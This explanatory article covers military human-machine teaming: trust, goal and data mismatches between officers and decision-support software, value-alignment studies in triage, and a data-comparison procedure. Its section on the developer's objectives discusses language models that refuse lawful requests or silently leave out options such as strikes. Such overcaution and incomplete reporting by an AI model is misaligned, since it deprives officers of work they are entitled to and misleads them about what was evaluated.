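# Human-machine teaming in the military: shared objectives, trust and differences in data

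## What a human-machine team is and why its members can disagree

A human-machine team consists of people and one or more AI-based systems whose tasks depend on each other and serve the same mission. In the military, the machine may sort intelligence reports, fly an uncrewed aircraft or suggest a diagnosis to a medic. Researchers also use the terms "human-AI teaming" and "human-autonomy teaming". *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares ten such labels by how closely people and machines work together and how autonomous the machine is, but the labels overlap a good deal.

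The US Department of Defense wants machines of this kind to be "trusted partners" of their operators as well as tools, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It hopes this will make operations faster and more effective, with people judging the context and checking what the machine does by itself. Any newcomer to a military team has a high standard to meet. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, points out that soldiers in the best small units can recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait, and that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time.

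### What separates a team from a tool

*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) observes that some military writing describes human-machine teaming by its promised benefits and never quite defines it. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, uses the example of an infantry soldier to distinguish tools from team members. The soldier depends heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are tools that raise one person's performance, and nobody counts them as members of the squad. Members of a team have their own roles and a common goal, and each one's work changes what the others must do. By the same test, officers who each report separately to a superior and receive separate orders are not a team either.

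This mutual dependence, or interdependence, comes in degrees. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) borrow a scale from the psychology of human teams. At the lowest level, members contribute to one result without interacting. At higher levels, one member must finish before another can start, or two members pass work back and forth. At the highest level, everyone works on the problem together.

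A teammate also needs some autonomy, the freedom to decide and act without a person's approval. The National Academies committee advises asking "autonomy from whom" and "autonomy to do what", because the answers change from act to act. A spacecraft component that switches itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that act, but perhaps for no other. Even a clever soldier has little autonomy for an act that requires an order.

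*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review by researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes automation, which performs a narrow task programmed in advance, from an autonomous system, which has some authority to direct its own actions and may respond to situations its designers did not foresee. In the review's example, a pilot sets the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases, but the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot is doing, and with the drone has to give up control and expect it to help when needed.

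Real and planned systems differ widely on both counts. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes assessments or actions for a person to decide on. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US forces in the 2026 war against Iran used one such system, the Maven Smart System, to generate courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out a mission. The uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft designs that Johnson (2023) describes in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* would fly in formation with an F-35 fighter, defend it from attack and coordinate joint strikes with its pilot. Hughes and Habli list a medical simulation in which four people diagnose a patient and choose the treatment while an AI system suggests diagnoses and runs the ventilator by itself. A bomb-disposal robot usually works more like a tool, since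 an operator steers it from a distance.

Research suggests that the line between a teammate and a tool is not very sharp in practice. Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 papers that report experiments on human-AI teams and found at least five quite different kinds of team under the one definition. In 18 of the 54 studies, the person's job was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision, which looks much like using a good tool. In most of the papers, one human worked with one AI system, often in a game, and only seven papers concerned aviation, military or space tasks. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one kind of team to another. To interpret a claim that "human-AI teams" did well or badly at something, readers therefore need to know who depended on whom, and for what.

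### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definition of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of trust in automation, which the National Academies report follows. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is whether the person follows, checks or rejects the machine's output. It often doesn't match trust, because self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task also affect what people do. An exhausted officer may follow a route planner she distrusts because she has no time to check it. It can even make sense to rely on a machine that does a job worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important.

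Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the person, and describes how much the system deserves trust. It depends on the job. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of a highly lethal attack drone, which a unit fighting an equal opponent may find very trustworthy but a humanitarian peacekeeping force may not. Wood also draws on a distinction that the psychologists Malle and Ullman based on how ordinary people use words for trust. Performance trust concerns whether an agent is capable and reliable, while moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system that always finds enemy vehicles but takes no account of civilians standing next to them earns a lot of performance trust but should earn little moral trust.

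Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. People who trust a good system too little leave it unused, while those who trust a system too much are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), which deals with the command and control (C2) of soldiers and machines together, describes both errors. It also raises a practical difficulty: one can ask a human colleague to show the analysis behind a decision, but people and AI systems communicate and process information differently.

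Teams guard against surprise with a shared mental model, which is a compatible understanding of the task and of each other's roles and limits. Chen and colleagues divide it into a model of the task (its goals and procedures) and a model of the team (who does what, and what to expect of them). The shared model does not need to include everything each member has learned. Lyons and colleagues note that passing every piece of information to every member would be slow and would remove the reason for having separate members. Members of a working team therefore have different data by design, and the team has to manage the effects.

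### Three sources of disagreement

Lee and See's definition of trust refers to a person's goals. This matters because a machine can perform its own task perfectly and still not help a particular person reach a particular goal. Even a long record of accuracy therefore does not establish that it will help.

In 2022, the National Academies committee wrote that most research on teams, AI and trust in automation assumes a shared goal. It argued that goals may diverge to various degrees in fast-changing and adversarial settings. For example, a squadron leader makes decisions on the spot, new information arrives elsewhere, and the wider strategy now conflicts with what some units are trying to do. Keeping civilians safe and accomplishing the mission can conflict in the same way. The committee added that people may distrust even a well-performing AI system if it acts on broader information than they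 have, because its actions then seem to serve some other goal. These points were expert judgement, and the committee had no measurement of how often such situations occur.

Lyons and colleagues would narrow the problem somewhat. A team takes its overall objectives from the organisation around it, so people should expect the machine to weigh only the immediate goals within that hierarchy. But a squadron leader and a planning system would still disagree about those immediate goals.

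A machine has no opinions, so "disagree" here means that its output points to one action and the person would choose another. The committee's account does not distinguish between several ways this can happen, though they call for different remedies. Suppose a convoy must bring wounded soldiers to a field hospital. Route-planning software proposes the short road over a bridge, and the officer in charge prefers a longer road through a valley.

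- Different objectives: the software ranks routes by travel time alone, while the officer also wants to keep the wounded away from enemy guns that overlook the bridge.
- Different data: the software has a drone image, a few minutes old, of fresh digging on the valley road, and the officer has only the morning's map.
- Different inference from the same data: both have a picture of a dark patch on the bridge, which the software classifies as a shadow and the officer takes for a shell hole.

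The three cases look identical from the outside, because in each one the software recommends the bridge and the officer prefers the valley. If she overrides the software in the drone image case, she may drive her patients over a mine. If she defers to it in the guns case, she exposes them to fire that the software gave no weight. General advice to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, doesn't help her until she can tell which case she is in.

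Armed forces already use commander's intent to keep people's objectives aligned. It is a short statement of a mission's purpose and desired end state, and it guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. A driver who reaches a broken bridge can work out what to do from "Get the wounded to surgery alive", but not from an instruction to minimise minutes on the road.

Differences in data usually stem from data management, which is how people collect, label, store, link, update, share and delete data. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what anyone did to it afterwards. The officer could use it to see that the drone image is newer than her map. An authoritative database is the one an organisation treats as the official record for a purpose. If that record is wrong, everyone who consults it may agree on the same mistake, as with the US intelligence maps that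 did not show that a building in Minab, Iran, had long since become a school.

Inference can go wrong through concept drift, which occurs when the world changes and the patterns a model learned no longer hold. A classifier trained on pictures of peacetime bridges, where dark patches were nearly always shadows, would still tend to classify dark patches as shadows in wartime. The National Academies committee lists concept drift among the factors that damage both trust and the alignment of goals.

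A decision threshold is the probability above which an agent acts. It depends on how bad each of the two possible errors would be. Suppose the software and the officer both put the chance of a shell hole at 20 percent. If the software's designers let it reject a bridge only above 50 percent, and the officer turns back at 10 percent, they interpret the picture the same way but choose different roads. Their thresholds reflect different judgments of how bad each error would be, so this is a disagreement about objectives, though it is easily mistaken for one about inference.

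Disagreement is riskier when the machine has more autonomy. With a decision-support system, the officer sees the proposed route and chooses which road to take. If the software steers the lead vehicle itself, she may not learn of the disagreement until the vehicle is already on the bridge.

### The dispute over "teammate"

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether to call such software a teammate. The National Academies committee defended the word, though it granted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what a good teammate does. It argued that the word directs designers to the right requirements: interdependent roles, mutual support and back-up when conditions change, and two-way communication. Researchers at NASA, the US space agency, likewise asked for two-way communication about the mission's goals and the reasons behind them. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in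 Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) adds that a system designed as a teammate can manage its side of the collaboration more actively. In one of the paper's patterns, a drone surveys an area by itself, and a person takes over when they notice that the situation calls for a moral decision.

Some experimental evidence supports the emphasis on communication. In human teams, members who pass on useful information before being asked tend to do better. Lyons and colleagues describe a simulated drone mission in which a software agent filled one of the crew's roles. These mixed crews performed as well as all-human crews of novices but worse than crews with an expert, and they volunteered less information. A designer who thought of the software purely as a tool might not have measured how much information the crews volunteered.

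The best-known critic of describing machines as teammates is Ben Shneiderman, professor emeritus at the University of Maryland. In *Human-Centered AI* (2021), he prefers "supertools" and "tele-bots", his word for devices under human control. His main objection is that computers are not legally or morally responsible for anything, which he thinks is especially important in the military, with its chain of command. He notes with approval that the US Air Force began to call its drones "remotely piloted vehicles", which makes clear that somebody is flying them. He also thinks the metaphor can harm design by leading engineers to imitate people. One team building a rescue robot had it describe its surroundings to the operators in text messages, although a photograph would have given them more information faster.

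Interviews with civilian designers and developers support part of the concern about responsibility. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), participants hesitated over language models that had begun to feel like collaborators because it was no longer obvious who was responsible for an error, and some delayed using capable systems or avoided them. They were comfortable treating a model as a teammate for brainstorming, where a person would judge the results anyway.

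The other complaint is that the word encourages people to credit software with intentions. Johnson cites a psychological theory that people see human traits in things under three conditions: they know far more about humans than about the thing, they badly need to explain what it does, or they lack company. Soldiers who work with an opaque system under fire could meet all three, though Johnson acknowledges that he is extrapolating, mostly from civilian studies. Wood repeats reports from more than fifteen years ago of one soldier who, with tears in his eyes, brought in a broken bomb-disposal robot and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. These were fairly simple machines, much closer to Shneiderman's tele-bots than to autonomous systems. People evidently grow attached to tools as well, so changing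 the word is unlikely to prevent such attachment.

People who call machines teammates and people who call them tools disagree less about responsibility than they seem to. The National Academies committee holds that a human should be in charge, and that being on a team does not make people and machines equal in authority or responsibility. Calling a machine a tool does not settle who is responsible for what either. A person who uses a tool starts the action and sets its limits, but *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of civilian workplaces, argues that this no longer describes software that starts tasks by itself. It finds both "tool" and "teammate" misleading and asks organisations to state explicitly who is responsible for what the software does.

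Wood suggests that the military model human-machine teams on its dog handlers and their dogs. A handler cannot fully explain or predict the dog's behavior, but knows its habits from long training together and remains responsible for letting it off the leash. Wood concedes that the comparison fails in several ways. Commanders want expendable machines, so a handler's affection for one may defeat its purpose. Unlike a frightened dog's mistake, a fault in networked software can spread to every vehicle that runs it, so Wood would tie such systems to their handlers much more closely than any dog.

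## Stating the objective so that people and machine weigh it alike

The route-planning software ignored the guns above the bridge because its designers had asked it only to find the quickest route. Commanders face a similar problem when people have to carry out orders in situations that the person who wrote them didn't foresee. They usually address it with commander's intent, which relies on things that people have and software lacks.

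### How intent works between people

An order normally contains a detailed plan and, separately, the commander's intent. The intent includes the purpose, the end state and often what has to happen for the mission to succeed. For the convoy it might read: "Get the wounded to surgery alive. Stay out of sight of the guns. All patients should reach the field hospital by nightfall." Subordinates often explain the intent back to the commander in their own words, so that the commander can correct misunderstandings before anyone leaves.

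The statement can be short because the listener fills in the rest. Nobody needs to write down that the driver must not run over refugees, or that a delay matters more for a patient who is bleeding than for one with a broken arm. Soldiers know this from training, the law and working with a particular commander. The commander also rarely states how much danger is acceptable to save ten minutes, so a good driver makes a sensible guess or asks over the radio. Software has this background only if somebody supplies it, and each way of supplying it loses some of it.

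### Four ways to give a machine an objective

The simplest way to state an objective is as a fixed rule, such as "never enter a building that the robot has not scouted". Anyone can check whether the machine obeys it, so rules suit absolute limits, such as an area where nobody may fire. But a rule leaves out its purpose, so this one would still forbid entry if a soldier were bleeding to death inside and the robot had a flat battery. Designers can add exceptions, but only for the situations they think of.

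Human-machine teams can agree in advance on "plays", an idea borrowed from team sports. Each play is a named procedure shared by the people and the machine. A person calls one and fills in a few details, such as which building to scout and how long to take, which makes each team member's actions roughly predictable to the others. The drawback is that when no play fits the situation, the machine continues with its current one until a person notices the mismatch.

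The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has built Assured Intent Messaging to direct machines in this way, using a standard set of digital messages for equipment from different manufacturers (Dstl, 2026). In a live trial in Texas in March 2026, one operator used it to control sensors, uncrewed platforms, target-designation tools and ground-launched missiles. The messages are small enough for weak radio links, and their common format avoids the errors that can occur when systems convert one another's data. Although the name refers to intent, Dstl says the standard supports the exchange of "clear, reliable instructions". Such an instruction can reach a launcher intact without including the purpose of the strike.

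A weighted reward function gives the machine something closer to a purpose. The designers assign a number to each outcome they care about and a weight to each kind of outcome, and the machine picks the action with the best expected total. The machine can therefore handle situations that no rule or play covers. But it ignores anything the designers leave out, as the convoy software ignored the guns.

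Finally, people can write instructions to a large language model, which could in principle receive the commander's intent word for word. A small change in wording can alter what the model recommends. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents software for steering a language model's decisions through its prompt, gives the example of an injured thief and an injured person who had tried to stop the thief. The model at first chose to treat the thief because the thief's injuries were more serious. When the prompt asked it to give a lot of weight to moral desert, the model chose to treat the other person first because that person had more "moral merit".

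Written instructions don't specify how much one consideration should count against another. "Give weight to moral desert", for example, doesn't settle how much worse the thief's injuries would have to be before the thief was treated first. The model will make some trade-off when the case arises, but the person who wrote the instruction can only find out what it is beforehand by testing the model on many cases.

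### What the weights do

A small example shows how much depends on the exchange rate. A soldier has to enter a building that may hold a gunman. A robot can scout it first, at a time cost of 10. If the soldier enters at once and the gunman is there, the harm is 100. Call the probability of a gunman p, the weight on harm w_h and the weight on time w_t. The expected costs are then:

- scouting first: w_t × 10
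- entering at once: w_h × 100 × p

Scouting is better when p is greater than 0.1 × w_t/w_h. With a weight of 0.8 on harm and 0.2 on time, that threshold is 2.5 percent. With equal weights, it is 10 percent.

| Chance of a gunman | Weights 0.8 and 0.2: cost of entering / scouting | Better choice | Equal weights: cost of entering / scouting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 / 2 | enter | 0.5 / 5 | enter |
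| 5% | 4 / 2 | scout | 2.5 / 5 | enter |
| 20% | 16 / 2 | scout | 10 / 5 | scout |

Two agents with identical data will therefore disagree whenever the probability lies between 2.5 and 10 percent, and agree everywhere else. A soldier and a machine could work together for a week in buildings that were all either very safe or very dangerous without the difference in their weights showing. More data would not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree on the 5 percent.

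The weights also mean nothing without the scale of the penalties they multiply. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) simulates a similar choice, in which a soldier can use an armoured robot for protection. It sets the penalty for deploying the robot at 10 and the penalty for meeting a threat without it at 10. An agent with equal weights would then never gain by using the robot, and would break even only if a threat were certain. With the numbers in the table, the same equal weights favour scouting when the chance of a gunman is above 10 percent. So a commander who tells the designers to "weigh safety and speed equally" has told them very little. The designers would learn more by asking how likely a gunman must be before the robot should go in first, and working out the weights from the answer.

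### Inferring a person's weights from their choices

Most people couldn't state their weights, so Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer them from behaviour. The machine starts with a range of possible sets of weights and a probability for each. It observes a choice, calculates how likely a person with each set of weights would have been to make it, and raises the probability of the sets that make that choice most likely. The method allows for human error by assuming that people usually, but not always, pick the option that is better by their own weights.

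Suppose the machine considers only the two sets of weights in the table and starts with a probability of 50 percent for each. At a building with a 5 percent chance of a gunman, the soldier sends the robot in first. A person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would do this about 88 percent of the time, and a person with equal weights about 8 percent, according to the formula Bhat and colleagues use for imperfect choices and their simulation's setting for how consistently people follow their own weights. This one choice raises the machine's probability for the more cautious weights from 50 to 92 percent. If the chance of a gunman had been 20 percent, both kinds of person would almost certainly have sent the robot in first, and the machine would have learned almost nothing. The machine learns a person's priorities mainly from cases where people with different priorities would choose differently.

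Trust makes the soldier's choices harder to interpret, because if she scouts when the machine recommends it, she may only be following the recommendation. In Bhat and colleagues' model, a person accepts a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise chooses for themselves. With trust at 0.9, accepting the advice to scout at 5 percent moves the machine's estimate only from 50 to 52 percent. If the machine had advised her to enter and she had scouted anyway, the estimate would again have risen to 92 percent. A machine that people rarely contradict therefore gets little evidence about their priorities, even if its estimate of them is wrong.

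The method also has to account for what the person knew. If the soldier scouted because she had heard voices inside, a machine that had only the drone's 5 percent figure would infer that she was unusually cautious. It would mistake a difference in data for a difference in objectives, and would then use the wrong objective at the next building.

### What happened when the machine adopted a person's weights

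*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) tested the idea on 54 students at the University of Michigan. Bhat and Shi ran the study with Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Jessie Yang of the University of Michigan. Each student searched a simulated town for gunmen in three missions of 40 sites. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and an AI adviser recommended whether to use the armoured robot. Deploying the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced health by 5 points. The student made the decision and then rated their trust in the adviser.

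The adviser worked differently in each mission. In one, it kept its own weights and assumed that the student shared them. In another, it estimated the student's weights to predict what the student would do, but still based its recommendations on its own. In a third, it adopted the student's weights as it learned them. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different students. For 30 of them, the adviser started from an average of earlier participants' weights, which turned out to be a good estimate. For the other 24, it started by treating all weights as equally likely.

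| | Own weights, no learning | Learned the person's weights but kept its own | Adopted the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: performance score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| No starting estimate: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No starting estimate: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
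| No starting estimate: performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Without a starting estimate, adopting the student's weights clearly increased trust and agreement, and students reported less workload and frustration. With a good starting estimate, adopting the weights didn't increase trust, and students said they would rely less on the adviser that adapted to them than on the one that didn't learn. Bhat and Shi suspect that the small adjustments made the adviser harder to predict. This suggests that if an army finds out beforehand what its soldiers typically care about, it might get most of the benefit of a system that studies each soldier individually. But the Michigan students were a fairly uniform group, and the average priorities of a mixed unit or a coalition may not be a useful estimate.

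None of the differences in performance was statistically significant, even though the score combined remaining health and remaining time according to each student's own stated priorities, the same standard the adaptive adviser was trying to meet. With 24 or 30 people, a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Bhat and colleagues, who report on the same 24 students, offer a simpler explanation: the drone's report usually gave people enough information to decide well by themselves, so they made much the same choices whatever the adviser recommended.

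In their simulations, a mismatch mattered mainly when the danger was high. With threats at about 30 percent of sites, simulated people kept trusting an adviser with different weights, but with threats at 70 percent they lost trust in it. Shared priorities didn't guarantee trust. When both the person and the machine were extremely cautious, trust was generally low, because the person judged each recommendation by how it turned out. Sending in the robot looks like a waste of time whenever the building is empty, even if the odds justified it.

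### Medics and the decisions that have no agreed answer

One can check whether a building held gunmen and count the injuries afterwards. Triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, is often harder to score because experienced medics disagree about what they should be trying to achieve. DARPA (2022), the US military's agency for advanced research, announced a programme called In the Moment for such cases. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained that the usual way to evaluate AI requires people to agree on the right outcomes. In the Moment instead measures how closely an algorithm matches trusted human decision-makers and investigates whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI system that matches them.

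Before a machine can weigh an objective as a medic would, researchers have to describe the medic's priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides triage scenarios and labels their answer choices as high or low on attributes such as risk aversion, chosen partly through interviews with triage experts. A language model gets a scenario right if it picks the answer that fits the attribute level it has to imitate. A high score therefore shows that the model is easy to steer, but not whether the attribute level it imitates is a sensible one.

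Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, focus on two attributes. One is how strongly a medic prefers to save the most lives, even if that means passing over the most badly injured person. The other is how much weight the medic gives to patients' expected quality of life. They turn each medic's answers into a profile that shows the usual tendency and how much it varies, and compare it with the profile of an AI system. Participants then see the decisions of an anonymous decision-maker, without learning whether it is a person or a machine, and rate how far they trust it and whether they would delegate to it.

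In the initial test, whose 32 participants included military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, matching was not significantly related to trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues thought this was partly a measurement problem. They had asked about 12 questions per attribute, but their early analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. Participants also often found the scenarios unclear. For the next study, the researchers added injury-severity scores to the scenarios and showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. Matching then predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives saved, but not for quality of life. When the researchers reanalysed the same data with a new way of scoring people's priorities, matching predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

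The new scoring may well be better, since it compares each person with a larger group and doesn't depend on experts' fixed scores. But the researchers came up with it after the old scoring gave a disappointing result, and a method chosen that way can fit chance patterns in one set of data. It would be more convincing if it made the same prediction for new participants.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a larger In the Moment pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training. When the supposed decision-maker made the same kind of choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. But the correlation was weak, at 0.15 among people recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among those from a paid survey site. "Alignment" here meant only that the two had chosen alike in similar scenarios,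 and people can be expected to think better of somebody who agrees with them.

The UK has tried the method on military medics. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Researchers measured each participant's priorities, first in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They looked at the number of lives saved, quality of life, "merit focus" (for instance, whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first) and whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background when injuries were comparable. An AI system then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't. Participants reviewed its decisions and judged whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system.

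No published results from these trials were known as of early October 2026. Dstl's account doesn't give the number of participants either, so the trials can't yet count as evidence for or against matching.

### Does matching improve decisions or just please people?

Nearly all of this work measures what people think of the machine, and so do the programme's next targets. Kitware, a software company that works on In the Moment, mentions in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* a goal of raising the preference for delegating to matched decision-makers from 60 to 85 percent, which a system could reach without saving more patients.

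There is a reasonable case for matching the machine's priorities to those of the medic using it. If medics disagree about values and no answer is correct, the medic responsible for the patients should at least get proposals that reflect their own considered priorities. A machine with other priorities would produce plans that the medic has to rework under pressure, or would replace the medic's judgement with its designers' without the medic noticing.

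Matching can also improve the result when the machine's behaviour affects it. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired people with robots that used either a correct or an incorrect estimate of their partner's attitude to risk. When the estimate was wrong, teams completed fewer tasks and earned less reward, both in simulation and with real people. Bhat and Shi got a different result, but their adviser could only make recommendations, and participants could manage without it. The two studies are compatible if a mismatch does more harm when the team depends more on the machine's actions.

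People act on differences in goals. In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (Lee, 2024), 132 participants, mostly recruited from a university, chose 13 of 20 patients for treatment. They could then keep their selection or delegate the decision to a collaborator, presented as either a person or a machine. Nobody delegated to a collaborator with different goals. Participants delegated most often to human collaborators who shared their goals, and this group also tended to do better at the task. Participants apparently delegated somewhat less often to machines with the same goals.

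One argument against relying on matching is that copying someone's choices is different from sharing their priorities. A tired medic who overlooks internal bleeding has made a mistake, even if her priorities are the usual ones, and a machine that sends the same patient to the back of the queue would count as perfectly aligned in the study by Smith and colleagues. Bhat and Shi describe earlier simulations in which a robot that acted on its estimate of what a person wanted did better than one that obeyed every order, provided that the person was not perfectly rational. A good machine teammate would share the medic's priorities and still point out the bleeding.

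A machine also shouldn't match some human priorities. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A medic who would treat a less badly wounded comrade before an enemy may be willing to delegate to a machine that does the same, but that willingness doesn't justify building it. Researchers have good reason to measure such preferences, because medics may have them, but whether a machine should adopt them is a question for the law and for commanders, which can't be settled by measuring medics' trust.

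Stating the objective also requires choosing whose priorities to use. Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating could let medics treat larger groups faster, with an experienced medic's principles guiding the people who provide the care. That would require a machine that matches the expert, but the hypothesis behind the trials is that people delegate more readily to a machine that matches them. A new medic whose priorities differ from the expert's might therefore place more trust in a machine that matches her, even if she could learn more from one that matches the expert.

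Correct weights may not be enough when the human and the machine have separate tasks. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) points out that matching the reward function suffices in the reconnaissance task because the human and the robot choose between the same two actions. For separate tasks, it recommends something more like a driving test.

Evidence so far suggests that matching a machine's priorities to those of its users makes people more willing to use it in some settings, but evidence that this improves the team's decisions is limited. Somebody judging a triage system could ask how well it performs on tasks that have right answers, such as spotting which casualties will die without immediate treatment. They could separately ask which priorities it applies where there is no right answer, and who approved them.

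### The developer's objectives

A commercial language model comes with its developer's objectives as well as those of the soldier, medic or commander using it. Some of the developer's objectives are in the terms of use, which restrict what customers may do with the model. Others are in the model's training, which can make it decline certain requests even when the contract allows them. For example, a staff officer with a lawful order to plan a strike on an artillery position might find that the model will not discuss strikes.

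In a decision-support system, a partial refusal is more dangerous than an open one because the officer may not notice it. If the model offers three courses of action and leaves out a fourth because its developer has limited what it will propose about attacks, she may assume that it evaluated the attack and ranked it lower.

Developers have good reasons for such limits. They know more than their customers about where a model is unreliable, and a limit can keep it away from tasks on which it would fail. A refusal may also prevent an unlawful order from being carried out, or stop an enemy from using the model on a captured laptop. If an army could switch off every limit with a sentence in the prompt, it would have to assume that others could too.

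The military's objection is that the developer is outside the chain of command. It doesn't know the circumstances of a particular request and isn't accountable for deaths that a refusal may cause. It can also change its rules. In January 2024, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policies but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. That change relaxed the terms, but a later one could tighten them, and a model update could change which requests the model refuses even if the terms stay the same.

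These arguments don't establish how often refusals disrupt military work. To find out, an evaluator would need to count how many legitimate requests the model declines or only partly answers, and how many unlawful ones it carries out. Either count alone can be misleading. For example, a model that refuses every request carries out no unlawful ones. Both counts apply only to the version tested, so a contract should require the developer to announce changes before they reach a unit in the field.

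## Comparing the data each side holds

Even if the convoy officer and the route-planning software weigh danger against time in the same way, they can choose different roads if the software has a drone image of fresh digging in the valley and the officer has only the morning's map. The recommendation alone doesn't reveal this difference in data, so someone has to compare what each side has.

In a large system, nobody can compare all the data each side holds. The Maven Smart System combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says these include satellites, data brokers, the military's own drones and sensors, and social media. Albergotti (2026) adds in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that language models such as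 Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system. A practical comparison therefore starts with one decision and covers only the few facts that decision depends on.

### A procedure

1. Write down the decision and the facts that would change it if they were false. For the convoy, these might be "nobody has mined the valley road" and "the guns still overlook the bridge".
2. Have the people write down what they believe about each fact, and how they know it, before they look at the machine's version. Otherwise they may fit their recollection to the screen.
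3. Trace the machine's version back to the original photograph, intercepted signal or soldier's report. The database that passed it on is not the source.
4. Fill in the nine rows of the table below for both sides.
5. Mark every row where the two sides differ, and every row that someone had to leave blank. A blank doesn't count as agreement.
6. Name a person to settle each marked row. If there is no time, tell whoever makes the decision that the fact is unsettled.
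7. Correct the authoritative database, and tell everyone who used the old entry.

| Row | Question | People typically | Machines typically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what observed this? | remember the fact but forget who told them | store a source, which may only be the last system that passed the data on |
| Coverage | What could the source have missed? | can often say where they haven't looked | show the same empty field whether someone checked and found nothing or nobody checked |
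| Age | When did someone last observe it? | forget the date, but expect things to change | keep an entry until someone deletes it, and may show the date of the last edit instead |
| Identifiers | Do both sides mean the same object? | use nicknames and landmarks | match numbers or coordinates exactly, even if someone has reused a number |
| Labels | What does the category mean, and who chose it? | use categories loosely, and drop them when they see something that doesn't fit | apply a label from a fixed list until someone changes it |
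| Links | Which other stores hold something on this? | carry news between unconnected systems, if they think of it | draw only on the stores that engineers have connected |
| Access rights | Who may see it? | may lack the clearance, or know something they may not repeat | hide what a user has no permission to see, often without showing that anything is missing |
| Provenance | What has anyone done to it since? | can explain their reasoning, with errors of memory | can log every step exactly, but only the steps taken inside the system |
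| Correction | Who may change it, and how fast? | change their own minds at once, but nobody else's | show a correction to every user at once, but only after an authorised person makes it |

Most of these differences result from how people and machines retain information. People know a great deal that they never write down. An officer may remember that the valley road floods after rain, or that a certain informant exaggerates. But people forget, and they take what they know with them when they move to another post. A machine has only what someone entered, but it keeps every entry, including those that stopped being true years ago.

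In the convoy's case, the officer's map came from the morning briefing and shows roads but no mines. The drone image is a few minutes old and covers only part of the valley, and the software has labelled the digging "disturbed earth". So far the machine has the better data. When the officer reaches the row for links, she remembers the engineers' work log, which neither she nor the software has checked. She would have missed it if she had only compared the map with the drone image. If the log shows that a repair crew dug a drainage ditch there at dawn, the valley may be safe after all.

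The row for age needs particular care because one entry can have several dates. Suppose an analyst labels a building from a photograph taken in 2013, and a colleague opens the entry in 2024 and saves it without changing anything. If the screen shows only "last updated 2024", the label looks eleven years more current than the photograph it is based on.

Military standards cover some of these rows. NATO forces commonly grade intelligence with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. The grade has no expiry date, so a report from 2013 can still be marked B2 long after the building it describes has changed owners. The US Defense Department's 2020 data strategy is broader and aims to make data visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy,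 interoperable and secure. Those goals are sensible for a whole department, but an officer can't use them to tell whether a particular entry is good enough for a given decision.

### The school in Minab

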